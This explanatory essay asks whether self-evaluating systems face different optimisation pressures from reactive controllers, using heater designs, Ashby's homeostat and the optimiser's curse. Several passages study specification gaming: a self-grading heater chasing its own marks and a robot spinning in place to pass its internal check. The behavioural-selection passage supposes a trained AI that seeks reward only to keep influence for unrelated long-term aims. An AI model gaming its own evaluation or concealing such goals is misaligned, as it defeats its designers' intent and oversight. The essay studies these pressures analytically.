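# Do self-evaluating systems face different optimisation pressures from reactive controllers?

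## Reactive controllers, self-evaluating systems and three kinds of optimisation pressure

A controller is a device or program that measures some part of the world and acts to change it. A household thermostat, for example, senses a room's temperature and switches the boiler on or off. Some controllers also compute how uncertain their measurements are or how well they are performing, and the result affects what they do next or what they learn. Examples include robots that track their own position and game-playing programs that estimate their chance of winning. Psychologists study comparable abilities in people and other animals.

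Engineers, training procedures and natural selection can all push a thermostat-like mechanism towards doing its job well. A system that scores itself might face a further pressure to do whatever raises its own score, and that score can conflict with the system's external reward. Researchers in several fields have touched separately on whether this further pressure exists and what happens when the score and the reward conflict.

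A *reactive controller* is a system whose output is a fixed function of its current input and perhaps a few stored values. A *self-evaluating system* estimates its own uncertainty or performance and uses that estimate when acting or learning. Its *internal evaluation* is the signal it uses to score its own state, options or outputs. The *external reward* is the score that comes from the environment, a trainer or a designer.

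Self-evaluation in this sense has a low threshold because it requires only self-monitoring. *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, by Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, covers a 2004 workshop held by the US defence research agency and distinguishes self-monitoring from two other abilities that people often confuse with it. A self-monitoring system evaluates its own internal processes and intervenes in them. Operating systems and insects do this, possibly without any general reasoning. Self-explanation is the ability to recount and justify one's actions. Explicit self-awareness requires a full model of oneself, including one's history, abilities and goals, in a form that a general reasoner can use.

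### One heater, four designs

Suppose a manufacturer sells a heating controller in four versions. The cheapest is a plain thermostat. Someone sets it to 20 °C, and it turns the boiler on when the sensor reads below 19.5 °C and off when it reads above 20.5 °C. A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does based on what it has observed, and this switching rule is the thermostat's whole policy.

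The *filtering heater* adds a Kalman filter, a standard procedure for estimating a quantity from noisy readings. The filter stores a best guess at the room's temperature and a variance that measures how far off the guess is likely to be. Every minute, it predicts the current temperature from a simple model of the house and the boiler's last setting, and increases the variance because the model is imperfect. It then corrects the prediction with the new sensor reading. If P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the sensor's noise, the filter moves its guess a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the way towards the reading and reduces the variance to (1 − K)P. For example, with a prediction of 18 °C, a reading of 20 °C, P = 1 and R = 0.25, K is 0.8, the new guess is 19.6 °C and the new variance is 0.2. The heater then fires the boiler according to the new guess, whereas the thermostat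 uses the raw reading.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the guess and the variance determine a *belief state*, which is a probability distribution over something the system cannot observe directly and is revised as evidence arrives. Such a system has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Over many evenings, the true temperature should fall inside the filter's 90 per cent range about 90 per cent of the time. A weakness of the standard Kalman filter is that its variance depends only on the model and the noise figures the engineer entered, not on the readings. If someone mounts the sensor above a radiator, the guess can be several degrees too high, but the variance does not change.

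The *critic heater* prompts the occupant to rate comfort from 0 to 10 every hour. The rating is its *reward*, the number that a learning system receives as a measure of success. Rewards arrive late, since the boiler setting at five in the morning affects how the bathroom feels at seven, so the heater learns a *critic*, a function that predicts how much reward is still to come from the present situation. It learns by comparing successive predictions. Suppose the critic predicts 30 points for the rest of the morning, the next hour's rating is 8, and the critic then predicts 25 for the remaining hours. The rating and the new prediction add up to 33, so the original prediction was probably 3 too low, and the learning procedure raises it a little. To choose a boiler setting, the heater works out what situation each candidate would lead to and picks the candidate with the highest predicted total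 reward.

The *self-grading heater* uses a grading program instead of the occupant's ratings. At midnight the program reads the day's log (temperatures, gas burned, how often someone used the override) and gives the day a mark out of ten. The learning procedure then makes the behaviour of highly marked days more likely. The manufacturer may have fitted the program to real ratings before the heater left the factory, but after installation every mark comes from the program.

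These designs differ from the thermostat because they estimate their own reliability, not because they are more complex. A *rule engine*, a program that applies explicit if-then rules to its inputs, might run an office block with four hundred rules, such as closing a room's radiator valve if a window there is open, or holding 12 °C on public holidays. It can be far more elaborate than the filtering heater, but it does not estimate its own reliability.

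McCarthy (1979) drew a similar line in terms of belief. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* argues that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to machines, including thermostats, if one does so conservatively. Quotewise's *Machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs* takes its title from a passage in which McCarthy added that the machines people have found useful to build rarely have beliefs about beliefs, and that programs will need them to reason about what they don't know. The filtering heater's variance is about the simplest thing that could count as a belief about a belief.

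### Three senses of "optimisation pressure"

The phrase "optimisation pressure" covers at least three things, and an argument about self-evaluation can go wrong by sliding between them.

*Outer selection* is pressure from the process that builds the system, whether that is evolution, training, or an engineer's choice among designs. For example, the manufacturer tries several switching thresholds and sells the one that draws the fewest complaints. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) uses shivering to distinguish two meanings of "adaptation". One is the change in some ancestral species when natural selection gave it the mechanism for shivering, and the other is an individual's use of that mechanism in the cold. Only the change in the species is outer selection.

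*Task incentive* is what the best policy for a given task and reward would do. In a stone house with slow radiators, the best policy for comfort starts the boiler an hour or two before anyone wakes. This doesn't depend on which heater is installed, so all four designs face the same task incentive as long as the task and the reward are the same. The thermostat cannot respond to this incentive because it has no clock. A task incentive is a fact about the task, and it changes a system only through selection, learning or an engineer who works out the best policy by hand.

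In *inner selection*, the running system keeps the options that its internal evaluation scores highest. This pressure distinguishes self-evaluating systems from reactive controllers.

| System | Internal evaluation | Source of outer selection | Inner selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | none | manufacturer's choice of thresholds | none |
| Rule engine | none | programmer's choice of rules | none |
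| Filtering heater | variance of the temperature estimate | engineer's choice of model and noise figures | none |
| Critic heater | predicted sum of future ratings | manufacturer, then the occupant's ratings | among boiler settings, at each decision |
| Self-grading heater | mark for the day just ended | manufacturer, including the design of the grading program | among habits, over many days |

The filtering heater has an internal evaluation, the variance, which determines how much weight the next reading gets. But nothing in the heater compares alternatives and keeps the ones with low variance, so there is no pressure inside it towards being certain. (Under some assumptions the best controller can even ignore the variance when it acts, a property that control theorists call certainty equivalence.) A system can therefore evaluate itself without any inner selection. The self-grading heater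 combines training with self-evaluation, since it produces the marks that select among its own habits. This is a problem because the best policy for earning good marks may not be the best policy for keeping a family warm.

### Selection and control

The word "optimising" is about as ambiguous as "pressure". People say that search algorithms and thermostats both optimise, but they mean different things, as Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum.

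A selection process tries out candidates. Simulated annealing, a common search method, constructs a possible solution, gets a score for it, tries another, and finally outputs one. Failed candidates use up only computing time. A control process follows a single path through the world. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which turns sensor readings into steering as it flies and cannot go back to try a different turn. Each decision has real consequences and changes what is possible later.

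The difference affects how optimisation can be measured. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring it by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. For a search, an observer can inspect the space and the scoring function, and compare the output with a random draw. A thermostat contains no set of alternatives, so the observer has to supply them, such as a house with no heating, a boiler that fires at random, or a boiler stuck on. How much optimisation a steady 20 °C represents depends on which alternative the observer chooses, and nothing inside the thermostat determines the right choice.

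A controller doesn't need to search, but it can. Demski supposed, without being sure about real missiles, that they steer using a simple model of the target's position and explicit formulae, which would make them similar to the filtering heater. A chess program is also a controller, because it plays each game once and cannot take back its moves, but it chooses each move by scoring many candidates, so it contains a selection process. Like the chess program, the critic heater is a controller with a selection process inside, so one can judge it both by how highly its own critic scores the settings it chooses and by how comfortable the house is. The search may find the settings its critic scores highest and still leave the bathroom cold, because it can do only as well as the model it searches. Demski compared this to the difference between a map and its territory. A conflict between internal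 evaluation and external reward is one way the map can be wrong.

It is unclear how sharp the distinction is. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The same options stay open at every pull, as in a search, but every pull wins or loses real money, as in control. Natural selection is also hard to classify. One commenter on the essay pointed out that an organism's fitness depends heavily on what evolution has already produced, whereas the candidates in a textbook search do not affect one another's scores. By the end, Demski was inclined to treat selection and control as two ways of analysing a system, both of them useful for some systems, but admitted he was still somewhat confused.

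Another commenter, who co-wrote the paper on learned optimisers (trained systems that run their own search) that prompted the essay, still saw a reason to care about the difference. In unfamiliar conditions, a system with a search inside will still find something that scores well by its own objective, whereas a pure controller seems more likely to stop working. The commenter had low confidence in this, because a controller without any search might behave coherently over a very wide range of conditions, and the damage ultimately comes from behaviour.

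### Ashby's homeostat

By then, the British psychiatrist Ashby had long since built the homeostat, a machine that straddles these categories. He completed it in March 1948, according to Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*.

It consisted of four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent a current to itself and the other three in proportion to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and these currents moved the magnets. The direction and strength of each connection determined whether the magnets settled in the centre or swung to the ends of their range. With good settings, the machine behaved much like a thermostat. If the operator pushed a magnet aside, the four units together would bring it back.

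A further loop changed the connections. When a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved through new settings until the magnet came back. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers. In a test on a single unit, he reversed a connection by hand, which made a stable arrangement unstable. The switch moved through three settings that failed and stopped at a fourth that worked.

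Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. An automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round will increase any roll and never correct the error. A homeostat connected the same way would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll was large enough to trip its switches, it would try new connections until the aircraft levelled out.

The 45-degree limit stood for the bounds on what Ashby called *essential variables*, quantities such as blood pressure that an animal must keep within limits to stay alive. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asked how an essential variable could go out of bounds without killing the animal, and in what sense it was essential if the animal survived. Ashby's partial answer was that the switches must trip before the variable reaches its lethal limit. But the machine is then monitoring a warning limit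 that stands in for survival, and it may stay within that limit in ways nobody intended.

Something similar happened when Battle put a homeostat on wheels, with the level of light as its main essential variable. The robot checked its variables every three seconds and drew new random connections whenever one was out of bounds. A set of connections counted as stable if it lasted a minute. In many of the stable solutions the robot spun on the spot, because staying in one place was often the easiest way to keep the light constant. Battle was more interested in goal-seeking movement and described these solutions as degenerate, but they passed the robot's internal evaluation.

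The homeostat can be described as either reactive or self-evaluating. Its internal evaluation is a single bit, in bounds or out, and it keeps or discards connections according to that bit, which looks like small-scale inner selection. Ashby called the process selective, but he also granted that if one counts the switch positions among the machine's variables, the whole machine follows one fixed law and does not differ essentially from an ordinary stable system. Di Paolo likewise offered two readings, one complex regulator or a simple regulator that reorganises itself. He traced the ambiguity to timescale, since a quantity that looks like a fixed parameter over a minute is a variable over an hour.

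Later designs keep the two loops and refine the trigger. Amir and colleagues described a "metacognitive loop" that detects departures from expectation, assesses them and applies a repair. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from reward by trial and error, tend to recover slowly when the rewards suddenly change, and in one study even a minimal version of the loop improved them significantly. In *RSCA*, Li used disagreement within an ensemble of models to switch an agent between reactive control and deliberate planning. Li gave the switch hysteresis, so that its present mode depends partly on its past, and reported 96 per cent less flickering between modes in noisy environments. A thermostat gets hysteresis from its separate on and off temperatures, and Li's switch is in effect a thermostat that responds to uncertainty instead of temperature.

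### Three positions

There is no standard paper on whether self-evaluating systems face different optimisation pressures from reactive ones, at least not in those words. The three positions below are reconstructions from control theory, reinforcement learning, philosophy, research on animal cognition and alignment theory (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). The people whose work supports a position have generally argued for something narrower than the position itself.

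One position is that self-evaluating systems do not differ in kind from reactive controllers. On this view, they are controllers with more internal state, and outer selection and the task explain their behaviour just as they explain the thermostat's. Another is that an internal evaluation is a second thing to optimise, so inner selection can push behaviour towards whatever the evaluation favours even where the external reward does not. A third possibility is that the answer depends on *coupling*, meaning what the evaluation feeds into, such as a figure on a display, a boiler setting, a learning update or the reward itself.

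## The view that there is no difference in kind

Someone who thinks self-evaluating systems are only controllers with more internal state can make four arguments, about training, hidden facts, lookup tables and interpretation. Each is meant to remove one apparent difference between a thermostat and more complex systems.

### Training scores behaviour

Suppose the manufacturer tests two critic heaters over the same winter. One has a critic that predicts comfort. The other's critic predicts how rarely the occupant will touch the override, which happens to correlate with comfort all winter. If both heaters choose the same boiler settings every hour, they earn the same ratings, and the manufacturer has no reason to prefer either.

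Let h be the history of what a system has observed and done, and let π(a | h) be the probability that it then takes action a. A system's expected reward in training depends on the system only through π(a | h), and only for the histories that come up. Two systems with the same probabilities for those histories therefore have the same expected reward, regardless of how they work internally.

The behavioural selection model of AI motivations, a proposal from AI safety research, applies this reasoning to what a trained AI will want. A cognitive pattern, such as a goal, habit or way of reasoning, gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to reinforce it. To predict an AI's motivations, one lists candidates, asks what each would make the AI do in training, and discards those that would score badly. Very different candidates can remain. An AI that wants reward for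 its own sake might behave exactly like one that seeks reward only to keep its influence for some unrelated long-term aim, or one with a patchwork of habits that happen to score well. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that training finds simple patterns more easily. The model treats an internal evaluation like any other pattern, so it survives if it improves behaviour or does no harm.

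The argument is right about scores, but most training does more than hand out scores. A common method changes a network's weights θ after each action by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | h),

where R is the reward and α a small step size. The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more likely, and it depends on how the network computes its output. Two networks can therefore behave identically, receive the same reward, and behave differently after the update.

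There is some evidence that how a network is produced affects its internal structure, even when its output is the same. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows what the network does on every possible input. One came from Picbreeder, where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, and the other was conventionally trained to reproduce the finished picture. Inside, they look nothing alike. Changing a particular weight in the bred network makes the skull's mouth open smoothly, while changes to the trained network's weights tend to distort the picture.

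Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, then studied how further training affects such pairs. Their simplest case is the function y = |x|. They built networks by hand that treat the two sides of zero as one pattern, so that a single weight can change both slopes. They compared these with networks that learned the function from scratch. They repeatedly trained both kinds towards a different slope and back, using only positive x. The hand-built networks preserved the original function on negative x much better, although a large enough jump in slope could break them too.

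These are toy problems, and neither involves self-evaluation. Still, they limit the argument from selection to a single round of scoring, because over many rounds what a system becomes depends partly on how it computes its outputs. A defender of the view can accept this, since internal structure matters in the same way for networks that never evaluate themselves.

### An uncertainty estimate as one more input

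The filtering heater acts on something it has computed about its measurements. Control theorists have a standard way of removing this apparent difference from the thermostat.

A controller's current input often leaves out facts that matter. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a small example. Two places look the same, but getting out requires a different action in each. A controller that always responds to the same observation with the same action never gets out. One that acts at random gets out eventually, and one that remembers what it has already tried should do better.

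The remedy is to treat the belief state as the thing the controller observes. Let b(s) be the probability it gives to the hidden state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes's rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

As in the Kalman filter, the sum is the prediction and the factor in front of it is the correction. The expected immediate reward of an action is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). The rewritten problem contains no hidden facts. If the model's probabilities are right, b keeps everything in the history that matters for future reward, so the best action depends only on b.

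For the filtering heater, b consists of the guess and the variance. Suppose the manufacturer adapts the heater for a frail occupant, so that it fires the boiler whenever the chance that the room is below 18 °C exceeds 5 per cent. With a guess of 19.6 °C and a variance of 0.2, that chance is about 0.02 per cent, and the boiler stays off. With the same guess and a variance of 1, the chance is about 5.5 per cent, and the boiler fires. One could still draw the heater's whole rule as a line on a chart, with the guess on one axis and the variance on the other, even though the heater seems to be acting on its own uncertainty. The thermostat's rule would be two marks on a single axis. Even an action that changes the heater's later uncertainty fits the scheme, as a move from one belief to another.

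The rewriting can require a lot of computation. A building with twenty windows, each open or shut, has about a million possible states, and in general the belief needs a probability for each. A more interesting problem is that the variance, unlike a thermometer reading, is only as accurate as the heater's model. When the model is right and the controller updates by Bayes's rule, its new belief, averaged over what it might observe, equals the prediction it made before looking, so it can't expect to raise the probability of a favourable state just by taking another reading. A learned estimator doesn't guarantee this. The rewriting turns a correct uncertainty estimate into an ordinary input, but it is much less clear what it does with an incorrect one.

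### The lookup table

One can also try to remove the estimate altogether. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a map from histories and goals to actions, which describes any fixed policy. If there are finitely many possible observations and actions, and the system runs for a limited time, the map is a finite list. Someone could run the critic heater through every possible morning, record the setting it chose each time, and build a box that only looks up the setting. The box would keep the house exactly as warm without having a critic or comparing candidates.

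If the thermometer distinguishes 40 readings and takes one a minute, the list would need 40⁶⁰ entries, or about 10⁹⁶, to cover a single hour. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such a list is also not a reactive controller in the usual sense, because it needs the entire history as its input.

The table can be smaller if it uses stored values instead of the history. If the filtering heater's guess and variance can each take 256 values, the table needs 256 × 256 × 40 rows, or about 2.6 million, which would fit on a cheap memory card. But each row must now give the next guess and variance as well as the boiler setting. The smaller table therefore still tracks how uncertain the heater is, using lookups instead of arithmetic.

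Another objection to the huge table is that it inherits the critic's mistakes. If the critic overrated a setting that leaves the bathroom cold, the table contains that setting, and explaining why requires mentioning the critic as well as the task. A defender can answer that the critic has then become part of the process that built the box, and that selection by such a process is outer selection. That seems right. It means that the line between inner and outer selection depends partly on when the settings are compared, even though changing the time of the comparison doesn't change the box's behaviour.

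### Models, doubts and interpreters

Perhaps having a model, or being uncertain, isn't something a system does by itself. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If so, the thermostat would have a model, like every other good regulator, and having one could not set self-evaluating systems apart.

The theorem behind the slogan is weaker than the slogan itself. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows, under strong assumptions, that a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, makes it as predictable as possible) must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpreted the policy as a model. Under that interpretation, even a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model.

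Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, offer a repair that makes the interpreter's role explicit. They count a system as a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the system and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then read each internal state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. For the thermostat, "boiler on" might become the belief that the room is between 19 and 20.5 °C. Virgo and colleagues proved that beliefs assigned this way always update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the next belief includes every state the evidence still allows.

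These beliefs involve no probabilities. Related work on Bayesian interpretations has stricter requirements. The observer must assign each internal state a probability distribution, and the distributions must change according to Bayes's theorem. In both cases, a system can usually be interpreted in many ways, and the observer has to decide where the system ends, what it is trying to do and how it is doing it.

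On this view, even a doorstop has a belief, because it too regulates something. It believes that the door is in one of the acceptable states, and this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs shift with every clue. They don't recommend taking the doorstop's beliefs seriously, and they regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real features of the system. So even on this view the detective has something the doorstop lacks, though the difference may be one of degree.

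Richard Kennaway defended the thermostat's simplicity in nearly the opposite way. He held that "model" has a clear meaning, namely a structure whose parts relate to one another as the corresponding parts of the modelled thing do. A thermostat's switching rule doesn't correspond to anything in this way. The designer had a model of the house but didn't put it in the thermostat. Critics replied that the sensor reading carries information about the room, and so is already a small model of it. Kennaway allowed that one could call a bent metal strip a one-variable model of temperature, but argued that the strip can't explain control, because a thermometer has the same strip and controls nothing.

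If Kennaway is right, purposeful-looking behaviour is no evidence of anything sophisticated inside, which fits the no-difference view. But he disagrees with anyone who thinks that whether a system contains a model depends on the observer. By his standard, some controllers contain models and others don't, and an engineer can find out by inspecting them. The filtering heater would count as containing a model, since it has one of the house, and the thermostat would not. People still use the term "model" in different ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among the things people call world models, and adds that even a plain action policy can be viewed as containing one implicitly.

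The same question arises about uncertainty. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, distinguishes a system that is itself uncertain from one that holds inconclusive data. Suppose a network is trained on product reviews to detect sarcasm, and the people who labelled them disagreed about those that say "Thanks a lot". If the network classifies such a review outright as sincere, it is not uncertain, even though its data are inconclusive.

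Rosa classifies a state by the role it plays in the whole system. A network might give a claim 85 per cent confidence inside a larger program that treats anything above 80 per cent as true. Rosa prefers to say that this program isn't uncertain at all, rather than that it is uncertain and ignores its uncertainty, since it reasons and acts as if the claim were settled. The original filtering heater is hard to classify by this standard. A high variance makes it revise its guess more readily, as one would expect of an uncertain agent, but its boiler rule doesn't use the variance. In the version for the frail occupant, the variance affects the boiler too.

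Rosa argues that a creature can be uncertain about its surroundings without representing anything about itself, a possibility that complicates experiments on animals. This gives some support to the view that there is no difference in kind, because some of what looks like self-evaluation may be ordinary information about the world. But a test based on causal role gives different results for different systems, whoever applies it.

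### What a competent agent must contain

Richens and colleagues asked whether someone could work out how the environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. This question has a definite answer, unlike the question of interpretation it replaced.

They considered agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n steps, with a chance of success at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Suppose an investigator wants to know the probability p that a boiler lights when it gets an ignition signal. The investigator gives the agent the goal of either pressing a red button and then having the boiler light at most k times in the next 100 attempts, or pressing a blue button and then having it light more than k times. An agent that is good at such goals must press the button for the likelier outcome. If it presses blue for low values of k and switches to red when k reaches 70, p is probably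 close to 0.7.

Richens and colleagues proved that an estimate of this kind, p̂, satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. It shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. In experiments on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

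By contrast, if an agent only has to bring about the right state at the next step, no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from its choices, even if the agent is optimal. The thermostat seems closer to this kind of agent, because it has no plans beyond its next switch.

The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes removed both assumptions for agents with δ below one half. But the goals in this extension refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell, and the best policy in the proof moves mostly at random after its first choice. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might need no knowledge of the hidden world.

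On balance, these theorems support the view that there is no difference in kind, even though they separate agents that must have a model from agents that need none. The requirement comes from the task and applies to every architecture. A lookup table that met the same goals would also contain the model, spread over its entries. The model an investigator recovers describes the environment and includes no estimate of the agent's own reliability. Richens and colleagues claimed only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. However, the theorems weaken the argument from interpretation, because the recovered probabilities are approximately the true ones and no observer chose them.

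### Next winter

A manufacturer cares about how a heater will behave next winter, and equal behaviour in training doesn't settle that. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, illustrate the problem with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and so do factors that nobody records. Two different causal models fit everything observed in training, and the AI might be using either. Then some patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. The average outcomes that follow from the two models, on a scale from 0 to 1, are these:

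| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, model B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI that picks whatever its model ranks highest would choose treatment 1 throughout training, whether it had model A or model B. With the second drug, it would stay with treatment 1 under model A but switch to treatment 0 under model B, so we can't tell from its past behaviour which it would choose. Past behaviour does sometimes rule out at least one decision in the new situation, and Bellot and colleagues derived an exact condition for when it does. Broadly speaking, the condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in training.

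Defenders of this view answer that thermostats have the same problem. Two thermostats may agree at every temperature from 10 to 30 °C and disagree at −20 °C because one has a sensor that freezes. Their policies always differed, but the tests covered only temperatures at which they agree. The same answer applies to learning if a system's training counts as part of its history. Two networks that respond differently to the same further training were never the same function of their histories. On this view, once the whole function is specified, self-evaluation explains nothing more.

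This is correct, but nobody ever has the whole function. An engineer predicting the untested part has to know something about how the system produces its outputs. For the thermostat, this is the physics of the sensor, while for the critic heater it is which setting the critic would score highest in a cold snap it has never seen. The defender can call this a difference in how one makes the prediction. An opponent would say that if the best way to predict a system in new conditions is to ask what it scores highest, then the scoring exerts its own pressure, which nothing in a thermostat does.

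## The view that self-evaluation adds a second thing to optimise

The case for a second thing to optimise starts from the delay between choice and reward. When the critic heater chooses a boiler setting, the occupant hasn't yet rated the result, so the heater can compare settings only by its critic's predictions.

A system that picks whichever option its internal evaluation scores highest is optimising that evaluation. It optimises the external reward only as far as the two agree, and they rarely agree perfectly, because the system learned the evaluation from limited experience or an engineer built it from a simplified model. For each option i, let

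v̂ᵢ = vᵢ + eᵢ,

where vᵢ is the reward the option would really earn, v̂ᵢ is its internal score and eᵢ is the error. An option can come top because its v is high or because its e is high. Choosing the highest v̂ therefore favours options that the evaluation overrates. This remains true if the errors average zero over all the options, because they don't average zero over the winners.

The argument requires only an imperfect score and a comparison between options. The system doesn't have to want a high score, or even represent the fact that it has one.

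### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several projects or policies and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The winner's curse in auctions is similar. A builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

Suppose the critic heater compares ten boiler settings that would all be equally comfortable. Each has a true value of 0, and the critic's errors are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is almost always too high. It is negative only if all ten are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

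More generally, the highest of n estimates falls below x only if all n do. The probability of this is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single estimate falls below x. Differentiating gives the distribution of the highest estimate, and its mean is

E[max v̂] = ∫ x · n Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve. For n = 10 this comes to about 1.54. On average, then, the critic predicts 1.54 points more than the chosen setting earns. The corresponding figures in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), which reproduce Smith and Winkler's examples, are 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four. For a hundred options it would be about 2.5.

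The true values need not be equal. Let c be the chosen option and b the option that is really best. Then

v̂_c − v_c ≥ v̂_c − v_b ≥ v̂_b − v_b.

The first inequality holds because b is at least as good as c, and the second because c had the highest estimate. The last expression averages zero because b is the same option however the estimates turn out, and its estimate is unbiased. So the overestimate of the chosen option, v̂_c − v_c, averages at least zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, it averages more than zero, because there is always some chance of choosing an option other than b.

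The overestimate shrinks as the differences between the options' true values grow, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated a choice among three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, and in 2007 they corrected their original figures, which were too low. With Δ = 1, the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average; the original paper reported 0.22. With Δ = 2, it picks the best option 92 per cent of the time and the average overestimate is 0.21.

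Errors that all the options share do no harm, because they don't change the ranking. For example, a badly placed sensor might make the critic overrate every setting by the same amount. Smith and Winkler considered two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high three times in four. If the errors always go in the same direction, it is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears.

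The curse also doesn't have to lead to bad choices. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is excessive optimism about the chosen option, which may still be the best one available. In the example with ten equal settings, the occupant loses nothing. For inner selection to make behaviour worse, the evaluation must usually be less reliable for some options than for others.

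Suppose the heater has used one setting for years and its critic correctly predicts a rating of 7. An unfamiliar setting would earn 6, but the critic's estimate of it has an error with standard deviation 1. The heater will wrongly choose the unfamiliar setting about 16 per cent of the time. With ten such settings, at least one will look better than 7 about 82 per cent of the time, so the heater will usually choose a setting that earns one point less. Searching more settings makes the heater perform worse here because each added setting is worse than the familiar one and gives the critic another chance to make a large error.

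### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates with some scepticism by combining each one with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true value before anyone estimates it. If true values vary around m with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the revised estimate is

m + K(v̂ − m), with K = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This has the same form as the Kalman filter's correction. Statisticians call it shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards m. If the prior is right, the result is the average true value of an option, given the estimates. The choice depends only on those estimates, so knowing which option won adds no information about its true value, and the bias disappears.

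For example, suppose ten settings have true values with mean 0 and variance 1, and the critic's errors also have variance 1. The highest raw estimate averages 2.18, but the true value of that setting averages 1.09. K is 0.5, so shrinkage halves the estimate, which makes it correct on average.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. A prior that is too wide leaves some of the bias in place. If the heater's prior gives the true values a variance of 4, K rises to 0.8 and the revised estimate averages 1.74, which is 0.65 too high. With a variance of 0.25, K is 0.2 and the estimate averages 0.65 too low.

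An imperfect prior can still improve the choice. Suppose the heater that had the correct value of 7 for its usual setting also had a prior that unfamiliar settings vary around 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. This prior would shrink an estimate of 7.54 to about 6.3, which is still a little too high but is below 7, so the heater would correctly keep its usual setting.

Ben-Haim asks where the necessary distributions would come from, and suggests a method that doesn't need them. Someone sets a minimum acceptable reward, and the system picks the option whose estimate could be furthest wrong before the reward fell below that minimum. If the occupant needs at least 6.5, an unfamiliar setting with an estimate of 7.54 fails if that estimate is more than 1.04 too high, whereas the familiar one is safe. Someone still has to choose the minimum and judge the relative sizes of the errors on different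 options.

A learning system gets its prior, or whatever does the same job inside its critic, from past experience, so it can correct for the optimiser's curse in familiar conditions but not in new ones.

### The thermostat's designer

Someone who sees no difference in kind can reply that the same curse applied to the thermostat when it was designed. The manufacturer chose its switching thresholds by counting complaints, and complaint counts are noisy, so the chosen thresholds probably looked better than they were.

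The reply is right, so selection on an imperfect score is not a problem only for self-evaluating systems. But selection at the factory still differs in some ways from selection inside a running heater.

One difference is how often selection happens. The manufacturer chooses once, while a heater that chooses every hour does so 8,760 times a year. Choosing more often doesn't necessarily make each choice worse, and it may even help, because the critic can be corrected each time an action turns out worse than it predicted. Until a flaw in the critic is corrected, the heater will exploit it whenever the same conditions return.

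The heaters also differ in who can inspect the result. The manufacturer can test the winning thresholds again in new homes, and the new complaint counts give an unbiased estimate because they played no part in the selection. An engineer can also check whether the two temperatures are sensible. The critic heater compares its options at five in the morning and leaves only a boiler setting to inspect. Its designers could make it record every prediction for comparison with the later rating, which would reveal the average bias, but that check also comes after the choice.

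The difference seems to matter most in new situations. In a record cold snap, the thermostat still switches at 19.5 and 20.5 °C. Those thresholds may be poor for the conditions, but the manufacturer has already chosen them and the thermostat doesn't compare alternatives. The critic heater keeps comparing settings even though its estimates are now less accurate, so it is more likely to pick one it overrates.

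### Learned optimisers

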